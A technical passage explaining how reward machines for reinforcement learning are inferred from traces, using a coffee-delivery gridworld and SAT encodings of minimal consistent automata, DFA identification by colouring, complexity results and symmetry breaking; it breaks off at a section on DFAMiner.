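# Learning reward machines from demonstrations and traces with SAT solvers and counterexamples

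## Tasks with memory, event labels and reward machines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward as it acts in an environment. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, usually with a handful of states, that at each step reads a short description of what has just happened and outputs the reward. An engineer can write a reward machine by hand, or a program can infer one from records of past behaviour, which is a newer and much harder problem.

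Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest step (where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up). Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office, but only if it fetched coffee first. Two agents enter the office from the same position with the same action, but only one has fetched coffee. They should receive different rewards, but a function of position and action alone must give them the same one because it doesn't take the earlier coffee trip into account.

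### From environment steps to traces

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a function $p(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses a labelled version. Its reward function depends on the whole history of states and actions, and it adds a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of event predicates and a labelling function $L$.

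An event predicate, also called an atomic proposition, is a yes-or-no test on the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee station". The labelling function maps each step $(s,a,s')$ to its label, the set of event predicates that are true at that step. Two predicates give four possible labels, including the empty set. Labels deliberately discard almost everything about the environment, because a task may depend on only two of the hundreds of cells in a grid.

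A trace is the sequence of labels $\ell_1 \ldots \ell_k$ and the sequence of rewards $r_1 \ldots r_k$ from one episode. Some authors record less. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) keeps the labels but, instead of the rewards, records only whether the episode reached the goal, hit a dead end or was still unfinished. A demonstration is an expert's trajectory and usually includes no rewards.

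Many label sequences cannot occur. A sequence is attainable if some run of the environment produces it with non-zero probability. For example, if the coffee station and the office occupy different cells, no attainable sequence contains a label with both events.

### The coffee task and its machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines with an office gridworld, where the agent moves in four directions, picks up coffee at one kind of location and delivers it at another. (Their version also has decorations that the agent must not step on. Xu and colleagues drop those in their coffee task, and so does the example below.) Two event predicates are enough:

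- $c$: the agent is at the coffee station;
- $o$: the agent is at the office.

At most one event happens at each step, and traces omit steps without events, so a label sequence is a string of $c$'s and $o$'s. The reward is 1 the first time an $o$ appears anywhere after a $c$, and 0 at every other step. Omitting eventless steps is harmless here because the reward does not depend on elapsed time. If the task rewarded delivery only within ten steps, the traces would have to include them.

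The simplest machine that can follow such a string is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, an input alphabet, a transition function that assigns exactly one next state to every pair of state and symbol, and a set of final states. It reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts the string if it ends in a final state. Three states are enough for the coffee task: $u_0$ (no coffee yet), $u_1$ (coffee fetched, not delivered) and the final state $u_2$ (delivered). This DFA accepts *co* and *occo* and rejects *oo* and *oc*.

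A reward machine replaces the final states with an output function. In the definition of Xu and colleagues it has a finite set $U$ of states, an initial state $u_0$, a transition function $\delta(u,\ell)$ that gives the next state after label $\ell$, and an output function $\sigma(u,\ell)$ that gives the reward for that same step. Automata theory has an older name for a device with outputs on its transitions, the Mealy machine. The size of a reward machine is its number of states. The coffee machine in full:

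| State | On $c$ | On $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no coffee yet (initial) | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | stay in $u_0$, reward 0 |
| $u_1$, coffee fetched | stay in $u_1$, reward 0 | go to $u_2$, reward 1 |
| $u_2$, coffee delivered | stay in $u_2$, reward 0 | stay in $u_2$, reward 0 |

On the string *occoco* the machine passes through $u_0, u_0, u_1, u_1, u_2, u_2, u_2$ and outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so the second delivery receives no reward.

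No smaller machine gives the same rewards on all strings over $c$ and $o$. State $u_1$ must stay separate because it is the only state that gives a reward for $o$. States $u_0$ and $u_2$ give the same rewards for any single symbol, but the string *co* earns a reward from $u_0$ and none from $u_2$. If every episode ends at the first delivery, two states suffice, because no attainable string continues past the rewarded $o$ and the machine's behavior in $u_2$ doesn't matter. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the 2018 paper, puts terminal states in a separate set and so counts coffee delivery as a two-state task.

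The choice of predicates matters as much as the choice of states. If the labelling function detected "the agent is carrying coffee" instead of "the agent is at the coffee station", the label at the office door would already show that the agent had picked up coffee. The machine would then need a second state only to record that it had already given the reward. Memory can be held in the machine's states or in the predicates, so if a learner gets one of them wrong, the problem may appear in the other.

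Definitions vary a little between papers, but the differences don't affect the coffee task. The 2018 paper applies the labelling function to states, while the journal version applies it to whole steps. Both let a machine output an entire reward function at each step, and call one that outputs a plain number a "simple reward machine". The table shows a simple reward machine. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) includes one accepting and one rejecting state in the definition and gives a reward of 1 only on transitions into the accepting state.

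Reward machines are similar enough to DFAs that methods for learning DFAs carry over to them. Xu and colleagues show how to translate any reward machine into a DFA. The DFA's input symbols are pairs of label and reward. It keeps the machine's states, all of them final, and adds one non-final sink state for pairs that the machine would never produce. The coffee machine becomes a DFA with four states that accepts $(c,0)(o,1)$ and rejects $(c,0)(o,0)$. Reward machines also share the limits of finite automata, so they can't represent a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a cell.

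### Making the reward depend on the present again

Once the machine is known, the history problem goes away. Treat the pair $(s,u)$, environment state and machine state together, as the state of a new decision process. When the agent takes action $a$ and the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, the machine reads the label $\ell = L(s,a,s')$ and moves to $u' = \delta(u,\ell)$. The new process therefore has

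$$p'\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big)=\begin{cases}p(s,a,s') & \text{if } u'=\delta(u,L(s,a,s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and its reward is $\sigma(u, L(s,a,s'))$, which depends on nothing earlier than the current pair. (On eventless steps the coffee machine stays where it is and outputs 0.) The two agents at the office door now differ in their present state: one is at the door in $u_1$, the other at the door in $u_0$. Any policy earns the same expected reward in the new process as in the original.

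Tracking the machine state enlarges the state space. Xu and colleagues use an office grid of 9 by 12 cells, so a three-state machine turns 108 positions into at most 324 pairs of position and machine state. Each unnecessary machine state would add up to 108 more.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates for each state $s$ and action $a$ the discounted future reward $q(s,a)$ that follows from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well afterwards. With a reward machine the agent keeps one such value function $q^u$ per machine state and picks its actions from the one that belongs to the current $u$. Toro Icarte and colleagues added a further trick in 2018. After each real step the algorithm updates all the value functions, because the machine determines what the step would have earned from any of its states. For every $u$ it moves $q^u(s,a)$ towards

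$$\sigma(u,\ell)+\gamma\max_{a'}q^{u'}(s',a'), \qquad u'=\delta(u,\ell).$$

If the agent enters the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the update for $u_1$ uses a reward of 1, so the agent learns something about delivering coffee before it has fetched any. After learning is done (with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no slipping), a cell five steps from the office has a value of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ in $u_1$. If the same cell is three steps from the coffee station and the station is four steps from the office, the cell has a value of $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ in $u_0$.

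Toro Icarte and colleagues proved in the 2018 paper that this procedure converges to an optimal policy when the value functions are tables. How much it helps in practice depends on the task. In the journal version, they compared ordinary Q-learning on the pairs with a variant that makes the extra updates, over 60 runs on the office grid. The variant learned much faster per step of experience but took more computing time, about 12 seconds against 2.5 on a single task. The difference was largest with a simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points. With the extra updates, it averaged nine laps by the end of training, while the standard algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps. On a second task, where the same robot had to pass a chain of points and received its large reward only at the last, the updates helped slightly and unreliably. All these machines were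 hand-written and correct, so the results show how much a good machine helps an agent, but not whether one can be obtained automatically.

### The smallest machine that fits

The learner has the traces but not the machine. The set of traces it must account for is its sample, $X$. A machine is consistent with the sample if it outputs exactly the recorded rewards on every trace in $X$.

A machine consistent with the sample is easy to build if no two traces give different rewards after the same sequence of labels. A tree with one state for each distinct prefix and the recorded rewards on its branches fits every trace, but it leaves the reward undefined for every unseen sequence. Xu and colleagues therefore look for a minimal machine, which has the fewest states of all machines consistent with a given finite sample. Such a machine generalises because, with few states, it has to treat many different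 histories alike.

A minimal machine can still be wrong. If the sample for the coffee task contains only the string *co* with rewards 0, 1, the smallest consistent machine has one state and gives reward 1 for every visit to the office. If the sample also contains a visit without coffee, the string *o* with reward 0, no one-state machine fits, because its only state would have to output both 0 and 1 on *o*. The true machine has three states and is consistent with every trace it generated, so a minimal machine for noiseless coffee traces never has more than three states, however large the sample.

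Trying every candidate machine works only for very small problems. With two symbols and rewards of 0 or 1, a machine with $k$ states has $2k$ table entries and $2k$ ways to fill each, so there are $(2k)^{2k}$ possible tables: 4 for one state, 256 for two, 46,656 for three and nearly 17 million for four (many of them the same machine with its states renamed). Xu and colleagues suggest using a SAT solver instead, a program that takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. For "($a$ or $b$) and not $a$", it would return $a$ false and $b$ true. If "and not $b$" were added, it would report that the formula is unsatisfiable. With one formula for each number of states, a solution for three states gives a machine, and a proof that two states are impossible shows that this machine is minimal.

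An SMT solver extends this to formulas that also contain numbers and other data types, such as the constraint "if the machine is in $u_1$ and reads $o$, the reward lies between 0.9 and 1.1". True/false variables work well when the reward is always exactly 0 or 1, but less well when it is noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses constraint solving to find minimal machines for noisy rewards.

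All of this is passive learning, in which the learner works from a fixed sample. In active learning, the learner can ask questions. Dana Angluin's classic 1987 framework allows two kinds. In the coffee task, the learner could ask what reward the string *cco* earns, or whether a proposed machine is correct. The answer to the second question is either yes or a string on which the machine is wrong. Active learning depends far less on which traces happen to be in the sample, but it requires a source of answers. A reinforcement learning agent can sometimes answer the first kind of question itself, by acting in the environment until it has produced the string. It has no comparable way to answer the second. The method of Xu and colleagues falls between passive and active learning, since each inference is passive but the agent keeps acting and adds every trace that contradicts the current machine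 to the sample.

### From hand-written machines to learned ones

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues had the user write the reward machine rather than have the agent learn it. They reasoned that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well see its structure. A year later, Xu and colleagues objected that expecting the user to write the machine is often unrealistic, because the structure of a task may be implicit and even a known reward function can be awkward to encode as a machine.

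Research on learning reward machines began to grow quickly in 2019, and much of it did not use SAT solvers. That year, Toro Icarte and co-authors published a method based on tabu search, a local search that avoids going back over recent moves. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) also tried integer programming, constraint programming and other local searches in the extended version, *Learning Reward Machines*, and got the best results from local search. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples, and Ardon and colleagues still build on that approach.

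The 2021 paper also raises a serious objection to looking for the smallest machine. In its example, a building has three rooms and a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. If "the agent just ate a cookie" is an event predicate, a machine with one state predicts every reward correctly. But one state can't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has already checked, so the machine is useless to an agent that needs to remember both. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for the machine that best predicts the next observation. The objection applies when the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. In the coffee task, the agent sees its own position and only the reward depends on the past, so a machine that gets the reward right on every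 attainable string supplies all the memory the agent needs.

The early learning methods also assumed that the labelling function is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed this among the open problems in the journal version, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to learn the machine and the labelling function at the same time. The assumption fails if, for example, the detector for $c$ also fires at a tea station. Some episodes then produce *co* with rewards 0, 1 and others produce *co* with rewards 0, 0, and no reward machine of any size is consistent with both.

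## Encoding the smallest consistent automaton as a SAT problem

A SAT solver works only with true/false variables, so a question about reward machines first has to become a question about such variables. The question here is whether some machine with $k$ states outputs the recorded reward at every step of every trace in the sample $X$. Xu and colleagues require two things of the formula that replaces this question. It must be satisfiable exactly when such a machine exists, and any solution must contain enough information to construct the machine. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, write such a formula out in full. (In their method a language model also suggests part of the task's structure, but the clauses below don't depend on that. They credit the approach to earlier work by Daniel Neider and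 co-authors.)

### Variables and clauses

Fix the number of states $k$ and call the states $u_0,\ldots,u_{k-1}$, with $u_0$ as the initial state. The unknown part is the machine's table of next states and rewards. The formula uses three kinds of variables:

- $d(p,\ell,q)$ is true if the machine moves from state $p$ to state $q$ on label $\ell$;
- $o(p,\ell,r)$ is true if the machine outputs reward $r$ on label $\ell$ in state $p$;
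- $x(w,q)$ is true if the machine is in state $q$ after reading $w$, where $w$ is a prefix of some trace in the sample, from the empty prefix $\varepsilon$ up to the whole trace.

Only rewards that occur in the sample need variables. (The letter $o$ has two uses from here on: with brackets after it, it is a variable, and on its own it is still the office label.)

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses as input. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and a solution must make every clause true. The condition "if $a$ and $b$, then $c$" becomes the clause "not $a$, or not $b$, or $c$". The arrows below are shorthand for clauses of this form.

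| Requirement | Clauses |
|---|---|
| One next state for each $p$ and $\ell$ | $d(p,\ell,u_0)\lor\cdots\lor d(p,\ell,u_{k-1})$, and $\lnot d(p,\ell,q)\lor\lnot d(p,\ell,q')$ whenever $q\neq q'$ |
| One reward for each $p$ and $\ell$ | the same two patterns for $o(p,\ell,r)$, over the rewards $r$ |
| Every run starts in $u_0$ | $x(\varepsilon,u_0)$, and $\lnot x(\varepsilon,p)$ for every other $p$ |
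| Runs follow the transitions | $x(w,p)\land d(p,\ell,q)\rightarrow x(w\ell,q)$ for every prefix $w\ell$ and all $p,q$ |
| Outputs match the record | $x(w,p)\rightarrow o(p,\ell,r)$ for every prefix $w\ell$ whose last recorded reward is $r$, and all $p$ |

The $d$ and $o$ variables describe the machine, and the $x$ variables connect it to the traces. Without the $x$ variables, the formula would have to list every route a trace could take through the machine. A trace of 20 labels has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible routes through three states. With the $x$ variables, the same trace adds at most 60 variables and 240 clauses, because the clauses for each step involve only the states before and after it. Traces that begin with the same labels also share the variables for their common prefix.

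With $|L|$ labels, $|R|$ different rewards and $|P|$ distinct prefixes, the formula has $k^2|L| + k|L||R| + k|P|$ variables.

### Why a solution is a machine

The clauses for next states and rewards make exactly one $d$ variable and one $o$ variable true for each state and label. These variables give a complete table, which defines a reward machine. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove by induction on prefix length that this machine fits the sample. They show that if the machine is in state $q$ after reading $w$, then $x(w,q)$ is true and every reward up to that point matches the recorded one.

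This holds for the empty prefix because the machine starts in $u_0$ and $x(\varepsilon,u_0)$ is true. Suppose it holds for $w$, after which the machine is in $p$, and the next label $\ell$ takes the machine to $q$. Both $x(w,p)$ and $d(p,\ell,q)$ are true, so the transition clause makes $x(w\ell,q)$ true. The output clause makes $o(p,\ell,r)$ true for the recorded reward $r$, so the machine outputs $r$.

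The induction only needs $x(w,q)$ to be true when $q$ is the state that the machine reaches on $w$. The clauses guarantee this, but they do not always make $x(w,q)$ false for the other states. Extra true variables are harmless because they can only add requirements that the table must meet.

Conversely, any consistent machine with $k$ states gives a solution, because setting $d$ and $o$ from its table and $x$ from its runs on the traces satisfies every clause. So if the solver proves that the formula has no solution, no consistent machine with $k$ states exists.

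To find a minimal machine, the learner builds the formula for $k=1$, then $k=2$, and so on, and stops at the first one with a solution. Xu and colleagues note that a binary search over $k$ also works. Adding a state that no run enters keeps a consistent machine consistent, so if one size has a solution, all larger sizes do too.

If the sample contains no contradiction, $k$ never needs to exceed $|P|$, because the tree with one state per distinct prefix fits the sample (with arbitrary entries wherever the tree has no branch). Contradictory traces, such as those from the faulty coffee detector, make the formula unsatisfiable for every $k$, so a program that raised $k$ until it found a solution would never stop.

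### Two traces by hand

Take two traces from the coffee task:

- $t_1$: the string *o* with reward 0 (the agent enters the office without coffee);
- $t_2$: the string *co* with rewards 0, 1 (the agent fetches coffee and delivers it).

Their distinct prefixes are $\varepsilon$, $o$, $c$ and $co$.

With $k=1$ there are 10 variables, and the formula can be decided without guessing any values. The run starts in $u_0$, so $t_1$ makes $o(u_0,o,0)$ true. The only possible next state on $c$ is $u_0$, so $d(u_0,c,u_0)$ is true, and therefore $x(c,u_0)$ is too. The second step of $t_2$ then makes $o(u_0,o,1)$ true. But a state can output only one reward on a label, so the two output variables cannot both be true. The formula is unsatisfiable, so no one-state machine fits.

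With $k=2$ there are 24 variables, eight of each kind, and 36 clauses. As before, $t_1$ makes $o(u_0,o,0)$ true, and the first step of $t_2$ makes $o(u_0,c,0)$ true. If $c$ led from $u_0$ back to $u_0$, the contradiction from $k=1$ would return, so $d(u_0,c,u_1)$ must be true. It follows that $x(c,u_1)$ is true, and the last step of $t_2$ gives $o(u_1,o,1)$. The two traces leave the other four table entries open, so several machines fit and the solver may return any of them. One solution is:

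| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | $d(u_0,c,u_1)$, $d(u_0,o,u_0)$, $d(u_1,c,u_1)$, $d(u_1,o,u_1)$ | $d(u_0,c,u_0)$, $d(u_0,o,u_1)$, $d(u_1,c,u_0)$, $d(u_1,o,u_0)$ |
| $o$ | $o(u_0,c,0)$, $o(u_0,o,0)$, $o(u_1,c,0)$, $o(u_1,o,1)$ | $o(u_0,c,1)$, $o(u_0,o,1)$, $o(u_1,c,1)$, $o(u_1,o,0)$ |
| $x$ | $x(\varepsilon,u_0)$, $x(o,u_0)$, $x(c,u_1)$, $x(co,u_1)$ | $x(\varepsilon,u_1)$, $x(o,u_1)$, $x(c,u_0)$, $x(co,u_0)$ |

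The true $d$ and $o$ variables give this machine:

| State | On $c$ | On $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (initial) | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | stay in $u_0$, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ | stay in $u_1$, reward 0 | stay in $u_1$, reward 1 |

This machine has the fewest states possible for these two traces, but it is not the true reward machine for the coffee task. Once the agent has fetched coffee, the machine gives a reward for every visit to the office, so it outputs 0, 1, 1 on *coo* where the true rewards are 0, 1, 0. Neither trace continues past the first delivery, so two states are enough to fit both. Two further traces, $t_3$ and $t_4$, will correct this once the agent starts acting on the machine.

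### Accepted and rejected strings

SAT methods for identifying DFAs are older than reward machines. The learner receives a set $S_+$ of positive strings, which the automaton must accept, and a set $S_-$ of negative strings, which it must reject, and looks for the smallest DFA consistent with both sets. For the coffee task, a string could count as positive if the agent has delivered coffee by the end of the string, so *co* would be positive and *o* negative.

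Only one part of the formula changes for a DFA. A DFA has no rewards, so the $o$ variables are replaced by one variable $f(q)$ per state, true if $q$ is a final state. The formula contains $x(w,q)\rightarrow f(q)$ for every positive string $w$ and $x(w,q)\rightarrow\lnot f(q)$ for every negative string. With *co* and *o* as the examples, two states are again enough, with $u_1$ final. An example string constrains only the state at its end, whereas a trace with rewards constrains the output at every step. In $t_2$, for example, the last reward is evidence about *co* and the first is separate evidence about *c*.

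The usual starting point is a tree built from the examples. Its root is the empty prefix, and each string adds a path from the root, reusing any nodes that earlier strings created. A node is accepting if a positive string ends there and rejecting if a negative string does. The other nodes have no label yet, which is why the tree is called an augmented prefix tree acceptor. The coffee examples give four nodes, with $\varepsilon$ and $c$ unlabelled, $o$ rejecting and $co$ accepting.

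The tree agrees with all the examples, but on its own it is a poor hypothesis. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) points out that if every unlabelled node rejects and every missing transition leads to a rejecting dead end, the automaton accepts only the positive examples. A learner has to merge nodes to generalise.

### Merging as colouring

Heule and Verwer (2010), in *Exact DFA Identification Using SAT Solvers*, treat the choice of merges as a colouring problem, an idea they took from Coste and Nicolas. Each colour stands for one state of the DFA, and nodes with the same colour merge into that state. A DFA with $k$ states exists if $k$ colours are enough to colour the tree under two rules. An accepting node and a rejecting node must have different colours. Two nodes must have the same colour if their parents have the same colour and the same symbol leads to both, since a DFA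 has only one next state for each state and symbol.

In the coffee tree, $o$ and $co$ need different colours because one rejects and the other accepts. The symbol $o$ leads from $\varepsilon$ to $o$ and from $c$ to $co$. If $\varepsilon$ and $c$ shared a colour, $o$ and $co$ would have to as well, so $\varepsilon$ and $c$ also need different colours. This is the same argument that ruled out a one-state reward machine. One valid colouring gives $\varepsilon$ and $o$ one colour and $c$ and $co$ another.

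Loops can create less obvious conflicts. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, give an example with positive strings *a*, *abaa* and *bb* and negative strings *abb* and *b*. The node for *ab* has no label, but it can't merge with the node for *a* because the merged node would have a transition on *b* back to itself. Then *a* and *abb* would end in the same state, but the DFA must accept *a* and reject *abb*. The nodes for *a*, *ab* and *b* all conflict with each other, so this sample needs at least three states, and three are enough.

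A direct translation of the second colouring rule needs clauses for every combination of two nodes reached by the same symbol and a pair of colours. The number of clauses therefore grows with $k^2|V|^2$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the tree. Heule and Verwer instead add variables for the DFA's transitions, called $d$ above. Each node is then compared only with the transition that leads to it, so the number of clauses grows with $k^2|V|$. For a tree of 1,000 nodes and 10 colours, ignoring constant factors, this reduces 100 million clauses to 100,000. The $f$ variables save more clauses. With 100 accepting nodes, 100 rejecting nodes and 10 colours, comparing every accepting node with every rejecting one takes 100,000 clauses, but linking each node to the $f$ variable of its colour takes 2,000.

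The link between nodes and transitions runs in the opposite direction from the reward machine formula. There, every state and label must have a next state, and the state after each prefix follows from the transitions. Heule and Verwer instead require that every node has at least one colour, and the transitions follow from the colours:

$$x(w,p)\land x(w\ell,q)\rightarrow d(p,\ell,q).$$

Each transition may have at most one target, so two nodes in the same state cannot have different next states for the same symbol. Transitions that no example uses can stay undefined and be filled in later.

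The later paper's wording of the colouring rule is the one to implement. Heule and Verwer's earlier *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata* states the rule backwards, requiring nodes of the same colour to have parents of the same colour. That would forbid the two-state machine above, in which *c* leads to $u_1$ from both states. The compact clauses listed in the earlier paper are correct, so the mistake affects only its explanation and the direct encoding.

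### Clauses that the formula could do without

Heule and Verwer also add redundant clauses, which do not change whether a solution exists. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, list nine kinds of clauses in the translation. Five do the necessary work: accepting nodes have final colours, rejecting nodes have non-final ones, every node has a colour, colours determine transitions, and each transition has at most one target. The other four are redundant:

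- each node has at most one colour;
- each transition has at least one target;
- a parent's colour and the transition from it determine the child's colour;
- two nodes that conflict, even indirectly, have different colours.

A SAT solver assigns a value to one variable, derives every consequence that the clauses force, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Redundant clauses help because they can immediately expose a contradiction that would otherwise take several attempts to find.

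In the coffee tree, for example, suppose the solver has given $\varepsilon$ colour 1 and tries colour 1 for $c$ as well. With a clause that keeps these two nodes apart, it rejects the attempt immediately. Without the redundant clauses, it has to try colour 1 for $o$, find that $co$ would then have to be both accepting and rejecting, and then try colour 2 for $o$ and find the same problem. With 20 colours, it might have to refute 20 such attempts. Clauses that require a target for every transition help in a different way, because once the solver has ruled out all targets but one, it can fill in the last without trying it.

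The redundant clauses made the formula about four times as large when Heule and Verwer tested them in the earlier paper, on randomly generated identification problems with 16 to 21 states. They compared the SAT method with and without these clauses against two searches based on merging states directly, and all four programs solved every problem within about five minutes. The merging searches were faster on average, but the SAT method with all the redundant clauses did best on the hardest problems. When the solver had to prove that no DFA of a given size existed, it spent about 90 per cent of its time on preprocessing, mostly reading the formula. On these problems, then, the redundant clauses were worth adding when the search was difficult, but not on easy instances.

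### Why ask for the smallest machine

A learner could return any consistent machine, and many larger ones are easier to find. Xu and colleagues, like Heule and Verwer, justify searching for the smallest by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. This preference can fail badly when there is little data. For example, the two-state machine above is wrong even though it is the simplest explanation of $t_1$ and $t_2$.

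Heule and Verwer took a similar view of sparse data when they entered a 2010 competition on learning models of software. The target DFAs had about 50 states, and in the hardest problems the learner received only an eighth of the training strings. They thought it unlikely that any search would recover the DFA that had produced such sparse data, so they generated many good candidates and classified new strings by a vote among them. They also merged states greedily until the remaining problem was small enough for the SAT solver, so the resulting DFAs were not necessarily minimal. On the hardest problems, their method classified 95 per cent of new strings correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the standard merging method, which was barely better than guessing. The improvement came from the whole combination, so it is not evidence that minimality alone helps.

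Xu and colleagues have a stronger reason to seek the smallest machine, because their convergence proof depends on minimality. With noiseless rewards, a minimal hypothesis machine never has more states than the true one. When a trace contradicts a hypothesis, the learner adds that trace to the sample. Every later machine must reproduce the sample, so the learner can never return to the rejected hypothesis. There are finitely many machines up to the true size, so the learner can change its hypothesis only finitely many times. For the coffee task, it can try at most 46,916 tables, the total number with one, two or three states.

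This argument depends on minimality. A learner that always returned the prefix tree would be consistent with every sample, but its machine could grow with each new trace and the learner might never converge. The proof also shows that the hypothesis machine never shrinks, because a number of states that is too small for one sample is still too small after traces are added. The learner can therefore start each new search at the previous $k$ instead of at 1.

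In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues gave up exact minimality and inferred the machines with a faster state-merging method. The guarantee does not cover this version, but they report that its policies usually converged to optimal ones.

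## Why the search is hard and how it is made faster

With two short traces, a few forced steps settled every formula, but no known method is this fast on every sample. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a DFA with at most $k$ states is consistent with a given set of accepted and rejected strings. Xu and colleagues point out that the same holds for reward machines.

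A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving the problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. A proposed machine is quick to check because a program only has to run it on every trace. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method for finding the machine exists.

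Allowing a machine to have more states than necessary does not make the search easy in general. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with at most $k^2$ states, where $k$ is the minimum, or with at most $k^3$ or any other fixed power of $k$. *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* (Wu, 2020) cites a result by Kearns and Valiant that, under common cryptographic assumptions, it is also hard to learn a DFA that is only probably and approximately correct.

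Pitt and Warmuth's result carries over to reward machines. Each string becomes a trace when a special label is added to its end. That label earns reward 1 if the string is accepted and 0 if not, and every other label earns 0. A reward machine with $k$ states fits these traces if and only if a DFA with $k$ states fits the strings.

### What this means for small machines

Both results concern the worst case over all samples, with no upper limit on $k$. For the coffee task, three states are always enough, and there are only 46,656 three-state tables. A program could try each table on every trace in time proportional to the sample's size. The same is true for any fixed number of states, labels and rewards.

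This argument fails when there are many labels, even if the machine has few states. A machine with $k$ states, $|L|$ labels and two rewards has $(2k)^{k|L|}$ possible tables. With three states, four labels give about 2.2 billion tables, and 1,024 labels give a number with about 2,400 digits. Trying every table is therefore infeasible for many small machines, and a SAT solver has to exclude large groups of tables at once. Neither theorem rules out a solver doing this quickly on ordinary samples.

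### Where the formula grows

The formula's $k^2|L|$ next-state variables grow with the number of labels, and its $k|P|$ run variables with the number of distinct prefixes, $|P|$.

With $n$ event predicates there are $2^n$ possible labels. Ten predicates give 1,024 labels, so a five-state machine needs 25,600 next-state variables, and with 20 predicates it needs about 26 million. Most of these labels never occur. Ulyantsev and colleagues take the alphabet from the example strings themselves, and a reward machine learner can do the same with its traces. But the machine then has no transition for a label that first appears later, so the learner needs a default, such as staying in the same state.

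A thousand traces of 50 labels each have up to 50,001 distinct prefixes. For a five-state machine, that makes about 250,000 run variables and 1.25 million clauses that tie the runs to the transitions. With ten predicates, most of the formula therefore comes from the traces, and the most effective remedies shrink that part.

### One numbering for each machine

State names are arbitrary. Swapping the names $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the coffee machine changes its table but not its behavior. With $u_0$ fixed as the initial state, a machine with $k$ reachable states can be written as $(k-1)!$ different tables: 2 for three states, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. The solver needs to find only one of these if a solution exists, but if none exists, it may have to refute every renamed copy of a candidate machine separately. Proving that $k$ is minimal always includes proving that $k-1$ states are too few,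 so the solver has to handle this second case.

Heule and Verwer partly solved this by looking for a clique, a set of prefix-tree nodes that all conflict with each other. These nodes must belong to different states, so the program can number those states in advance, and $k$ must be at least the size of the clique. If the clique is smaller than $k$, the other states can still swap numbers.

Ulyantsev and colleagues remove the remaining freedom by allowing only the numbering that a breadth-first search would produce. This search starts at $u_0$ and follows its transitions in alphabetical order of their labels, giving each new state the next free number. It then does the same from $u_1$, and so on. In the coffee machine, $c$ leads from $u_0$ to a new state, which must be $u_1$, and $o$ leads from $u_1$ to another, which must be $u_2$. The copy with these two names swapped is ruled out because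 its first transition leads to $u_2$ instead of $u_1$.

To express this in clauses, the formula gives each state except $u_0$ a parent, the lowest-numbered state with a transition to it. Three requirements fix the numbering:

- the parent has a lower number than the state itself;
- the parent of $u_{j+1}$ never has a lower number than the parent of $u_j$;
- if $u_j$ and $u_{j+1}$ share a parent, the alphabetically first label that leads to $u_j$ comes before the first one that leads to $u_{j+1}$.

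Ulyantsev and colleagues tested this on random DFAs with 10 to 20 states and two symbols, using 50 strings per state and a limit of one hour. At 13 states, breadth-first numbering took 196 seconds on average and the clique method 1,146. From 14 states on, the clique method solved fewer than half of the problems in time, while breadth-first numbering still averaged 903 seconds at 20 states. (Averages in their table can cover only the runs that finished, so the figures for the largest sizes may be flattering.)

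The effect is even clearer when no solution exists. In another test, the solver had to show that no five-state DFA fitted strings from a six-state one, even if one per cent of the accept/reject labels could be wrong. This took 12 seconds with breadth-first numbering and 257 seconds without any symmetry breaking. When both DFAs had one more state, it took 110 seconds with the numbering, and most runs without it failed to finish in half an hour.

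For reward machines, however, the number of extra clauses grows with the square of the number of labels. With five states and 1,024 labels, the clauses about alphabetical order alone number more than eight million, and they remove at most 24 copies. Adding them doesn't seem worthwhile unless the learner first drops the labels that never occur.

### A smaller automaton in place of the prefix tree

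The prefix tree has separate nodes for two prefixes even when their recorded futures are the same. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) replaces the tree with the smallest automaton that stores the same examples. Each state of this automaton is accepting, rejecting or "don't care", which is used for strings the sample has no information about.

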